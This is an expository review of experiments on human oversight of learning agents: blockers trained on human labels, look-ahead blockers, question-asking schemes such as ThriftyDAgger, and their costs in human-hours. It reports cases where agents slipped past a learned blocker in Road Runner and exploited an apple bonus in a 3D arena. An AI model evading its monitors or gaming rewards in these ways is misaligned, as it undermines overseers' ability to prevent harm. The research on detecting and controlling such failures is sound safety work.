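A second overseer doubles the human-hours, to 5,340 for the careful Pong agent. Suppose each overseer misses 20 per cent of catastrophes, and either of them can block an action. If their errors are independent, both miss the same catastrophe 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the pair would let through 40 of 1,000 attempted catastrophes, compared with 200 for one overseer.

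People often miss the same target on a second look, because some targets are hard for anyone to see. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, showed people the same displays twice. In one condition, people missed 41 per cent of targets the first time and 36 per cent the second. If these errors had been independent, people would have missed 15 per cent of targets both times, but they missed 20 per cent. Across four conditions, Wolfe and colleagues estimated that the display itself determined between 11 and 30 per cent of the misses and chance accounted for the rest.

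If those shares applied to the two overseers, together they would miss between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent of catastrophes, rather than 4 per cent. This estimate is rough because the experiment tested one person looking twice. Two people might notice different things, but they might also share a poor camera angle, grow bored at the same hour, or each rely on the other to speak up.

Adding a second watcher has had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues note that having two radiologists read each scan, a common practice in Europe, clearly reduces missed cancers. Becker and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments, only one of which found that a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

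An employer who uses both methods can at least measure how far their errors are from independent by having each overseer separately judge the same 1,000 planted catastrophes and counting how many both miss. This measurement covers only the kinds of danger the employer thought to plant.

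## Experiments in which real people oversee simulated agents

If a trained blocker works, a person has to stay alert for only a few hours instead of a whole training run. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2017 on three Atari games. The blocker stopped every catastrophe in the two games where the danger was simple, but failed in the third.

### From overseer to blocker

In the first stage of the experiment, the game was slowed to human speed, and a person watched every frame of a fresh agent's play for about 4.5 hours and blocked catastrophic actions. The researchers then paused the game and trained an automated blocker on the person's decisions. Finally, they ran the game at its usual speed for 12 to 24 hours with the blocker in the person's place.

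An Atari agent's deaths do no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophes. They chose entering the strip at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the defensive barriers in Space Invaders, where the player fires at aliens from behind them, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird. An agent can avoid most of these by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

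The blocker was a convolutional neural network, a common kind of image classifier. It took in the screen and the agent's proposed action and returned a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions that more closely resembled those the person had blocked. The blocker stopped any action that scored above a chosen threshold.

A false negative lets a catastrophe happen, while a false alarm only wastes one of the agent's moves, so Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. A threshold of 0.05, for example, would block every action with a higher score, including many safe ones, and the agent might never get far enough to earn points. This trial and error does little harm in a game, but the designers of a delivery robot might discover that they had raised the threshold too far only after an accident, such as a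 fall down the stairs.

The blocker also needs a replacement for each blocked action. In Pong, the researchers specified "up". In Space Invaders, the replacement kept the agent's movement but dropped the "fire" command. Road Runner has no move that is always safe, so the agent chose again until the blocker accepted its action. To keep the game going, the blocker never stopped the action it rated least dangerous, even if every available action was fatal.

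Saunders and Sastry, the two authors who acted as overseers, had chosen the catastrophes themselves and had a strong reason to pay attention, so they were probably faster and more accurate than hired staff would be.

### How many catastrophes got through

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight by the person and then the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not stop.

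Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but had no blocker after the initial period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. They also scored worse than the agents with a blocker. The experiment showed no sign that frequent blocking confused agents, which might have happened because blocked actions no longer have their usual effects.

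The Pong blocker worked on agents it had not been trained on. The researchers tested it with differently configured versions of the original agent, an agent that used another learning algorithm, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. It stopped every attempt to enter the strip without preventing the agents from mastering the game.

Reusing a blocker across agents considerably reduces the human time needed for oversight. Researchers often train many agents on one task to compare algorithms, and a blocker that works for ten of them needs only 27 minutes of human watching per agent. But the Pong result may not carry over to harder tasks such as Road Runner, where the danger looks different depending on the agent, because Pong's forbidden strip looks the same whichever agent approaches it.

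### The Road Runner failure

Agents that play Road Runner often learn to die at exactly the right moment, which sends them back to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. A human player would see that this makes no progress through the game, but an agent that only maximises its score can end up dying this way over and over.

An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and for a long time deaths were rare. But after 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. In videos, the researchers saw the agent run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The bird looks different in that position from anywhere else, which is presumably why the blocker did not recognise the danger.

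The agent got past the blocker without needing to understand it, by trying actions at random. Whenever the blocker let a fatal action through, the extra points made the agent more likely to repeat it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes. A blocker's errors are therefore more dangerous when the agent gains from them. In Pong, entering the strip earned nothing, so an occasional error by the blocker would have given an ordinary agent no reason to go back in.

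The failure also shows how little of the training the overseer had seen. The blocker learned from 20,000 labelled frames, and the agent found its new trick after about 16 million, 800 times as many. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, an overseer would have had to watch for about 3,600 hours to see it.

After 20 minutes of label correction, the retrained blocker cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. Twenty minutes is only 0.06 seconds per label, so the researchers can't have judged every frame again. According to the paper's appendix, they reviewed whole episodes and looked for frames where the blocker disagreed with the person's label. Checking these disagreements took far less time than collecting more examples would have.

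The repair depended on someone noticing the failure, which was easy because the game counts deaths. Outside a game, the first sign of a failed blocker could be the accident itself. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back to label more data as the agent's behaviour changes. They did not measure how often a long run would need this, so the 4.5 hours covers only their first attempt at a blocker, and keeping one reliable may take much longer.

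### Why the blocker has to stay on

Saunders and colleagues tested whether agents still need a blocker after learning to avoid a catastrophe. They counted how often agents that had already mastered Pong still tried to enter the forbidden strip. The blocker stopped these attempts, each of which would have been a catastrophe without it.

Two explanations were possible. The agent normally picks its actions partly at random, so it might sometimes make a bad move by chance. Or continued learning might be erasing what it knew about the strip, a kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. To test these explanations, the researchers switched off the randomness, the learning, or both. The table gives the average number of attempts per 1,000 episodes.

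| How the agent picks actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 12 | 3 |
| Always its top-rated action | 79 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's actions while it was still learning made the attempts more frequent, perhaps because an agent that comes to rate a bad action highest then takes it every time. Switching off learning cut the attempts by three-quarters in the agent that acted partly at random and eliminated them in the agent without randomness. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move also swung between one in a billion and 0.3. Forgetting is the most plausible explanation for most of the attempts.

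The only agent that made no attempts had stopped both learning and exploring, so its training was over. Designers who remove the blocker during training would have to accept some catastrophes. Even if they keep it, the agent may change in ways that make the blocker's old training examples less useful.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, saw similar behaviour in simulated robots, where an unsupervised agent kept having accidents even after it had settled on a good policy. As part of their remedy, they stored memories of safe and unsafe events separately and trained on equal numbers from each, so that the rare accidents were not lost among ordinary experience. Agents with this divided memory had significantly fewer accidents but still had some, so a blocker would have an easier job but would still be needed.

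### Blocking several steps ahead

The Atari blocker assessed only the present moment, which is too late if, for example, a delivery robot is already moving too fast to brake. Xu and colleagues tried to give earlier warnings by combining blockers with a learned model of the environment, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

Before each action, their system uses this model to predict what will happen if the agent follows its current policy for up to ten steps. Four separately trained blockers score each predicted step for danger, and the system averages their scores. If the average for any step exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a safer action and takes that instead.

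In one of their tests, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the harder version, the puck travels up to 0.025 units per step and can change its speed by only 0.002 per step. From full speed, it needs about 13 steps and 0.16 units of distance to stop. Looking ahead ten steps covers 0.25 units at full speed, which is enough to start braking in time.

The researchers compared this system with a version of the 2017 scheme that had the same blockers and planner but could not look ahead. The simpler version worked when the puck could stop at once. It failed with the slow-braking puck, with a robot arm that had to avoid a bar, and in two tasks with a four-legged walking robot. The look-ahead system had fewer accidents in all of these, but came close to zero only with the puck. Its designers also have to know roughly how far ahead a danger must be visible.

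Xu and colleagues report only about three hours of human labelling for the puck and the arm and five for the walking robot, at roughly 0.1 seconds per label. At that rate, people gave about 108,000 and 180,000 labels, which would have taken 24 and 40 hours at the speed of the Pong overseers.

The labelling was fast partly because only the obstacle itself counted as unsafe, so nobody had to judge whether the agent was heading for it. Even so, 0.1 seconds is the fastest pace that Saunders and colleagues considered possible for a person, and Xu and colleagues do not say who did the labelling. A few lines of code could have marked the same fixed obstacles, so Xu and colleagues' figures are weak evidence of how fast people can work.

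They also made catastrophes more frequent during labelling, which keeps the catastrophe ratio low. They sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle, and they withheld the penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not learn to stay away. Saunders and colleagues had used a similar method in Space Invaders, where an agent blocked from shooting the left-hand barrier learned to stay beside it and rarely went near the other two. They estimated that waiting for the agent to move would have taken 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the centre and on the right of the screen, which solved the problem.

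These shortcuts assume that the designers already know where the danger is and can put the agent there as often as they like. This is possible in a simulator, but with a real delivery robot, somebody would have to carry it to the top of the stairs repeatedly and stop it each time. Withholding the penalty makes the overseer's work more dangerous, because the agent keeps heading for the edge as often as it did at the start of training. If the overseer misses one attempt in 20, the robot would fall about six times in the course of collecting 120 labelled attempts.

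Labelling only the obstacle also requires a source of examples. Xu and colleagues mention that a person can stop the agent just before contact and label the move as unsafe. Otherwise the blocker learns from collisions that have already happened. They also suggest using old accident records, which would save a lot of time in a field that has them. But neither the records nor the chosen starting positions would include a danger that nobody has met before.

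Penalties also matter after labelling ends, because an agent that is blocked but not penalised stays dependent on the blocker. In one test, Xu and colleagues blocked the puck's dangerous moves without penalising it for approaching the forbidden area. The agent never settled on the best policy, and it learned about the danger only when the blockers failed.

### Judging accidents that never happened

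A person could also teach an agent about falls by judging imaginary ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method for this called ReQueST. The system first learns a model of the environment from recorded experience. It then uses the model to generate short sequences of behaviour, which a person labels as good, unsafe or neutral. The system trains a second model to predict these labels. Finally, the agent plans its actions using both models.

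The system selects four kinds of imaginary sequence for the person to label. In the first, several copies of the label-predicting model disagree. The second are sequences the model rates very highly, which lets the person catch it rewarding something bad. The third are those it rates worst, which supply plenty of unsafe examples, and the fourth are unlike anything the person has labelled so far. This selection lowers the catastrophe ratio in the formula for human-hours without requiring the agent to attempt a real catastrophe.

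Reddy and colleagues tested the idea with scripted overseers, programs that stand in for a person and give the correct label at once. In a simple navigation task, the system learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained only on real experience failed 75 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured the new method, though, because the researchers deliberately put a trap where those agents would rarely encounter it in training, then started them close to it in the test.

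The safety argument also had a gap, because the model of the environment came from random exploration, which can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues point out that several tasks can share one model, which would spread the harm from any early accidents across those tasks. Sharing the model would not protect the people hurt in those accidents.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced both the random exploration and the scripted overseers with paid contractors. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate that opened when it stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

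Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering through the arena, with instructions to explore as widely as possible without falling. Their recordings were used to train the model of the environment. Contractors spent another ten hours on reward sketches, in which a person watches a short imagined clip and draws a curve showing how well the agent is doing at each moment. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and drops to its minimum when it is near the edge.

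The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard agent, trained on the true rewards, collected all three but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them slips by the contractors while exploring. If the standard agent fell 900 times, that range would mean roughly 45 to 300 falls by the contractors.

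Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent these slips and think that incentives to be careful would reduce them. When they removed the recordings that contained falls and repeated the training, including new sketches, the finished agent was not significantly less safe, so the system did not need real accidents to learn from. But the method transfers the risk of exploration from the agent to the people steering it, and in a real building their mistakes would have been real accidents.

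### Paid hours and hours of play

The contractors recorded 15,000 attempts at the task, or about 10 million frames. A full attempt of 900 frames lasts about 15 seconds, which is 60 frames per second, so the play itself lasted

10,000,000 / 60 = 166,667 s, or about 46 hours

The contractors were paid for 160 hours, about three and a half times as long as they spent playing. An average attempt lasted 11 seconds but took 38 seconds of paid time. Rahtz and colleagues don't say how the rest of the time was spent, but starting new attempts, learning the controls and taking breaks would all have added to it. They describe the work as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness because the display lagged behind the controls.

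Steering was still a much faster way to collect data than judging frames one at a time. Judging 10 million frames at 0.8 seconds each would take 2,200 hours. A person who steers produces 60 frames a second without judging each one separately.

The sketches were slow by comparison. The ten hours produced about 25,000 reward values, one for each frame, at 1.4 seconds per value. Those frames covered about seven minutes of imagined play. The work may have taken longer than ten hours, since a sketch took about 90 seconds according to the same paper, and at that rate the 700 sketches would have needed 17.5 hours.

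Fewer sketches might have been enough, since the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250. The researchers also tried replacing the sketched curves with labels of good, unsafe or neutral. These should be quicker to give, but the agent then struggled to collect even one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten, so the labels contained almost no examples of success. A curve is useful even when the clip ends before the agent reaches an apple, because it can rise as the agent gets closer.

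The figure of 170 hours appears to cover one version of the arena. The study used six, each with its own model of the environment, so the total would be about 1,000 hours if each needed a full set of recordings and sketches. The figure also excludes the time the researchers spent repeatedly watching recordings, ranking sketches by how badly the model fitted them, correcting the worst and retraining the model.

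Computing requirements also rose. Training one model of the environment took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. The finished agent then needed about 15 minutes to plan a 15-second attempt, with 50 machines working in parallel, which would be too slow for a delivery robot.

The imagined world was sometimes too blurred to judge. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences could turn into patches of colour. The agent also exploited a bonus that the designers had added for eating an apple. The system gave this bonus whenever its predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, so the agent could collect it repeatedly without eating anything by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

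Rahtz and colleagues could not reliably tell from the models alone how well the agent would behave, so they chose the settings of their reward model by running agents in the arena and comparing the results. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world task. The method also needs people who can explore safely, which is reasonable to expect in an arena with apples but much less so in helicopter aerobatics. It works best when danger has visible warning signs, and is less suited to cases like a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, which is safe until it opens its gripper.

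### Overseers who make mistakes

The Atari experiments relied on two motivated researchers. For *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan instead recruited students with little or no experience of the driving simulator they would supervise. The researchers added random delays to the controls and sometimes sped up the simulation to imitate the difficulties of operating a vehicle remotely.

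They compared two kinds of training methods. In some, the student watches constantly and takes over when necessary. In others, a program called a gate decides when to hand the student control. One gate learns to imitate people's past interventions, much as the 2017 blocker did, but it calls for a person instead of blocking the action. Xue and colleagues trained their own gate on the student's feedback. After each call, the student says whether the call was justified and whether the latest stretch of human driving was better than the one before.

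All four methods in the table trained for 20,000 steps. The safety cost is the number of collisions and departures from the road during training, and the success rate comes from later tests on unfamiliar roads without human help.

| Who decides when the person takes over | Steps involving the person | Safety cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, watching constantly (method PVP) | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
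| The person, watching constantly (method RLIF) | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| A gate that imitates past interventions | 9,400 | 66 | 0% |
| A gate that learns from people's feedback | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

Even with a student watching at every step, the car collided or left the road about once every 315 steps. The delays and the students' inexperience make this a hard test, but the result is a useful correction to estimates that assume an overseer never misses anything.

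The imitating gate halved the person's involvement with little change in the safety cost, but its agent never completed a test drive. The gate may not be the only cause, because that method also trained the driving agent differently. Xue and colleagues changed only the gate in simulated walking tasks with scripted overseers. In the task with the largest difference, the imitating gate reduced the agent's average score from 118 to 6, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. In another, the score fell only from 94 to 90.

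One reason for the poor results is that a gate trained on interventions also learns people's bad habits. Xue and colleagues show a drive in which the imitating gate called for help although the car was safe, and suggest that people had been overcautious near hazards. Mistakes in the labels caused a related problem for the Road Runner blocker. Asking people afterwards whether a call was justified gives them time to think, which they don't have when they must decide during a drive.

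Students still had to stay at the controls because the gate could call them at any moment, but the work became less tiring. On a five-point scale, they rated the concentration required at 1.6 with the new gate, compared with 4.5 and 4.7 for constant watching, and their anxiety at 2.0, compared with 3.5 and 4.3. Sessions lasted no more than 30 minutes and were followed by at least three hours of rest, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would feel at the end of a working day.

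People who step in can also choose poor corrections. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes a study in which eight people familiar with operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot during training on three tasks. They tended to intervene when its progress stalled. The researchers used estimates from a fully trained policy to compare each correction with the robot's own proposed action, and found the human's action better in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases. Some corrections that were rated worse may have been part of a different but workable plan, and the corrections were aimed more at restoring progress than at preventing catastrophes. Still, the finding is a good reason to train a blocker on when people step in and to be more careful about copying their corrections.

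Much of the recent work on learned intervention also emphasizes progress. *UniIntervene* (2026), which trained a model to decide when a real robot needs correcting, suggests that slow, unproductive exploration takes more human effort than catastrophic failure. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also automates the corrections but keeps a person available to take over if needed for safety. Saunders and colleagues wanted to remove the need for that person. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) concludes that neither human operators nor learned systems for requesting help have been shown to detect every unsafe state.

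## Experiments on asking for help only when unsure

In the driving experiment by Xue and colleagues, students had to stay at the controls because the gate could call them at any moment. A system that can wait for an answer frees the person for other work. Most such systems calculate a score at every time step and call a person when the score crosses a threshold. Fewer calls save more human time, but safety depends on the system calling before every catastrophe, and few of the experiments tested whether it did.

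### How a system decides when to ask

One sign of an unfamiliar state is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of policies trained on different random samples of the same data. Where the data contain plenty of similar examples, the policies propose similar actions, but elsewhere they tend to diverge. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use the variance of the proposed actions as a measure of novelty:

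Novelty(s) = (1/d) × Σᵢ Var(a₁ᵢ, a₂ᵢ, …, a_Kᵢ)

Here K is the number of policies, d is the number of components in an action, such as speed and steering angle, and a₁ᵢ is component i of the first policy's action in state s. The variance is 0.4 if five policies propose steering angles of 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10 degrees, and 330 if they propose −30, 10, 25, 0 and −5 degrees.

Another method measures the distance from familiar states directly. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) tested a version in *Reward-DAgger* that trains a network z to map familiar observations to points clustered around zero. The score for an observation o is its distance from zero, ‖z(o)‖.

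A familiar state can still be difficult, such as a narrow gap that the robot often fails to get through. Hoque and colleagues therefore add an estimate of risk:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal after taking action a in state s, with later successes counting for less. This discount makes a slow route look risky even if it is certain to succeed. If each step reduces the value by 1 per cent, a guaranteed success 50 steps away is assigned a risk of 0.39. The estimate also measures failure to finish the task rather than harm, so a robot that knocks over a visitor but still delivers its parcels counts as a success.

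Other systems ask when progress stalls. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, track a measure of progress J, such as the average score per episode or the distance to the goal, and ask when

ΔJ < −ε, or J has not improved for P steps

where ε is the largest tolerated decline and P is the system's patience. Li and colleagues use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to rate the robot's progress from 0 to 1. Their system calls a person if the rating has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 readings and dropped by at least 0.05, or if it has shown no upward trend over the last 225. A progress trigger may give no warning of a robot that is rolling briskly towards the stairs, if the stairs lie on the way to the next office.

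The designers must also choose a threshold, which they can base on a budget. If they want the robot to ask in 1 per cent of states and have scores for 10,000 states it has already visited, they set the threshold at the value that only 100 of those scores exceed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that because thresholds control the intervention rate, the method depends on accurate estimates. The budget can also be too small. If 3 per cent of states are dangerous and the system asks about only the worst 1 per cent, it leaves two-thirds of the dangerous states unreviewed, even if it ranks them perfectly.

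### ThriftyDAgger step by step

ThriftyDAgger combines novelty, risk and a budget. It trains a robot to imitate a person, and Hoque and colleagues leave its use in reinforcement learning to future work, but the rule for requesting help doesn't depend on how the robot learns. The procedure is as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the system trains an ensemble of policies on the recordings.
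2. The robot attempts the task alone, and the system stores the states it visits.
3. The system trains Q on both sets of data. The training target is 1 at the goal. Elsewhere it is the value of Q at the next step, slightly reduced.
4. The system sets the thresholds for calling a person at the novelty and the risk that only a share α of the robot's past states exceeded.
5. While the robot is in control, the system checks each new state and calls the person if either novelty or risk is above its threshold.
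6. While the person is in control, the system compares each human action with the one the robot would have taken. It hands control back only when the two are close and the risk is below the median for past states.
7. After each episode, the system retrains the policy on the person's actions and Q on all the data.

The stricter rule for handing back control prevents rapid switching when the risk hovers around the threshold. It makes interventions longer but less frequent.

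In a simulated task, Hoque and colleagues set α, the target rate of switches to human control, at 1 per cent. Novelty triggered switches at a rate of 1.15 per cent and risk at 0.79 per cent. Each rate is close to the target, but together they come to 1.94 per cent because either signal is enough to call a person. Keeping the total near 1 per cent would require halving α or combining the signals before setting the threshold.

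### Asking to learn and asking to prevent harm

A system can ask a question because the answer would teach the agent a lot (active querying) or because the agent is likely to make a mistake (uncertainty-triggered review).

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, studied active querying on its own. Their agent receives rewards as usual but sees them only if it pays a query cost c each time. It tries to maximise its total reward minus its total query costs. To decide how often to ask about an action a in state s, one of their rules estimates the value of information (VOI), which is how much more the agent would earn per episode if it knew that reward:

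number of queries = k × E × VOI / c

where E is the number of episodes left and k sets how readily the agent asks. If knowing the reward is worth 0.02 per episode, 4,096 episodes remain, k is 1 and each query costs 10, the agent should ask eight times.

One of their test environments, the "long-Y", shows how the two reasons for asking can conflict. It is a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to pass through the corridor, so knowing the rewards there cannot improve its choices, and only the two states beyond the fork are worth asking about. But the agent begins equally unsure about every state, so if it decided when to ask based on uncertainty, it would ask throughout the corridor too.

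If the corridor were in an office building and might contain a toddler or a wet floor, the uncertainty rule would be safer. With active querying, the robot would save its questions for the fork and could do harm before getting there. The answer would also come too late, since Krueger and colleagues' agent accepts a penalty to see the reward of an action it has already chosen. The two rules agree more closely when the choice comes at the start. In the "Early Fork" environment from Schulze and Evans's *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), every later reward affects the first decision, so the agent should query everywhere.

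Krueger and colleagues compared several querying rules in three small environments, with query costs of 1 and 10. The value-of-information (VOI) rules did best in the long-Y environment because they ignored the corridor. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, they earned more reward than rules that chose a number of queries by simulation, but did worse overall because of their query costs. At the higher query cost, never asking did remarkably well in the chain. The researchers caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

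Some newer systems, such as the one in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), use one score both to choose new training data and to raise an alarm when a robot is about to fail. This is convenient, but the long-Y suggests that a score tuned for learning could be poor at detecting danger.

### Asking for rescue

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) wanted to free people from watching for moments when an agent gets stuck. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm moves a mug around a table and cannot retrieve the mug after dropping it outside a marked boundary. A classifier estimates whether the agent can still get back to where it started, and the agent calls for help when that estimate falls below 0.5.

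The person then resets the scene and labels past states as reversible or irreversible. Once the agent gets stuck, it stays stuck, so the person only has to find the moment when it happened. They check the middle of the record, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a record of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 checks. In a maze task, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states, whereas earlier methods needed a label for each state.

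The mug task took 80 resets and 1,021 labels, and a peg-insertion task took 124 resets and 2,083 labels. Resets averaged about one per 25,000 steps, and requests became rarer as training went on. If a reset takes two minutes and a label ten seconds, the mug task would take about five and a half hours of human time.

However, the agent asks only after the mug is out of reach. The labels teach it to avoid such states later, but nobody prevents the first accident. That is acceptable for a mug on a table, but not when a robot could fall down a staircase.

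### Fewer interruptions, more work done

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. After training, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a robot trained with a person watching constantly and deciding when to step in. With either the novelty signal or the risk signal removed, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 49. But in successful training episodes, people took an average of 43.6 actions with ThriftyDAgger and only 20.3 when they decided when to step in. Some of the improvement may come from having about twice as much human behaviour to imitate.

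In a user study, ten people each supervised three of these simulated robots in sessions of 350 time steps. With the automatic methods, they also played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help. SafeDAgger calls a person when it predicts a large difference between the human's action and the robot's, and LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for handing back control.

| Who decides when the person takes over | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
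|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, watching constantly | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Even with ThriftyDAgger, people spent about half the session controlling a robot. They found 19 pairs per 100 steps when they were not controlling a robot, compared with 16 with LazyDAgger and 15 with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them most. Scores varied a lot between people, so the difference is only suggestive, but one would expect it if each interruption also uses up some of the time around it.

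### Does it matter when the system asks?

An experiment has to compare a trigger with asking for help at random times to show that the trigger's timing is good. Two studies from 2025 made this comparison, both with scripted overseers.

Muraleedharan and Anamika trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube, and a program gave the corrections. Their progress-based rule also had a limited budget and a waiting period after each query.

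| When the system asked | Success rate | Share of budget used | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |

The progress rule and random asking both needed half as many queries as constant asking, and random asking earned slightly more reward than the progress rule after subtracting query penalties. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task was simple enough for help to be equally useful at many different moments. Constant asking took only 1.33 queries per success, so an attempt apparently lasted one or two decisions. A task this short can show that half the queries are unnecessary, but it is a poor test of whether a rule picks the right moments to ask.

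Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer benefit from choosing. After each episode, their system asks four simulated trainers about the actions whose merit is most uncertain. If p is the estimated probability that an action is the best of N available, the system first calculates

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) / (N − 1))

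and then the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂ (1 − p′)

H is highest when p is 1/N, meaning the system is completely uncertain whether the action is the best, and falls to zero when the system is certain that it is or that it isn't.

In one experiment, an agent gave insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. The adult patient's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range 60.6 per cent of the time without feedback, 80.4 per cent with feedback on random actions and 88.6 per cent with feedback on the most uncertain actions. Results for a child and an adolescent followed the same pattern. In all three patients, feedback on random actions produced 70 to 80 per cent of the improvement achieved with feedback on the most uncertain ones.

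The benefit of choosing questions depended on the task. In a taxi game with many good routes, random questions worked just as well. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, choosing helped most when the agent had to pass through several narrow gaps. Erskine and colleagues did not test an agent that always asked, so their results do not show how much performance the agent lost by asking fewer questions. Their agent also asked its questions after the episode, when the virtual patient had already received the wrong dose.

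### From queries to hours

The table multiplies the number of queries in a run of 100 million steps by the time each query takes. The figure of 0.8 seconds per judgement comes from Saunders and colleagues, whose overseers watched Pong continuously. The longer times are assumptions.

| Steps that trigger a query | Queries | Hours at 0.8 s | Hours at 10 s | Hours at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
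| 1% | 1,000,000 | 222 | 2,780 | 16,700 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 22 | 280 | 1,670 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 2.2 | 28 | 167 |

The 0.8-second column is almost certainly too optimistic. Someone who has been watching the robot already knows where it is, what it is carrying and which way it is moving, so they only have to take in what has changed before each judgement. Someone doing other work has to stop, find the robot on the screen and work out how it got there before judging, and then needs time to get back into that work.

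Hoque and colleagues include this cost in their formula for the burden on the person:

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the time spent on each intervention, all measured in time steps. When L is large, the number of interruptions matters more than their length. In the peg task, people took 13.2 actions per successful training episode with LazyDAgger and 43.6 with ThriftyDAgger, but LazyDAgger interrupted them 1.46 times and ThriftyDAgger 0.88 times. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if each interruption costs more than about 52 steps of lost time.

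If answers are slow, asking for help only when unsure can take more human time than constant oversight. Judging all 100 million steps at 0.8 seconds each takes 22,000 hours. If a query takes a minute, asking saves time only when fewer than 1.3 per cent of steps trigger one. At ThriftyDAgger's combined rate of 1.94 per cent, the queries would take 32,000 hours.

The table also includes only the time spent answering. Suppose a simulator runs at 50 steps per second and pauses for each query. At a query rate of 0.1 per cent, a question arrives after every 20 seconds of training. If each answer takes ten seconds, the person spends 280 hours answering and another 560 waiting in gaps too short for other work, so the employer pays for about 830 hours. On a physical robot that takes one step per second, the gaps last 17 minutes, long enough for other work or for helping other robots, but the run would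 take more than three years.

False alarms increase the number of queries. Li and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger and another uncertainty-based method on four tasks with a real robot arm and human helpers. Both often called for help during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds of training.

### When the model is confident and wrong

Each of these triggers relies on models trained on past experience, so it may fail to detect that a danger is new. Suppose a delivery robot has trained in a building without glass doors. When it reaches one, all five policies in its ensemble may agree on driving straight ahead because the camera image looks like an open corridor. The distance score could be low for the same reason. Hoque and colleagues trust their risk estimate only near states on which it has trained, and rely on the novelty signal elsewhere.

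Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether an ensemble could warn of catastrophes in new situations. They trained five agents on a simplified platform game in which the player jumps over lava, then tried them on 1,000 unfamiliar levels. Agents that played perfectly in training still fell into the lava on new levels. The system calculated a score for requesting help from the five agents' estimates of future reward:

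U = α × μ + β × σ

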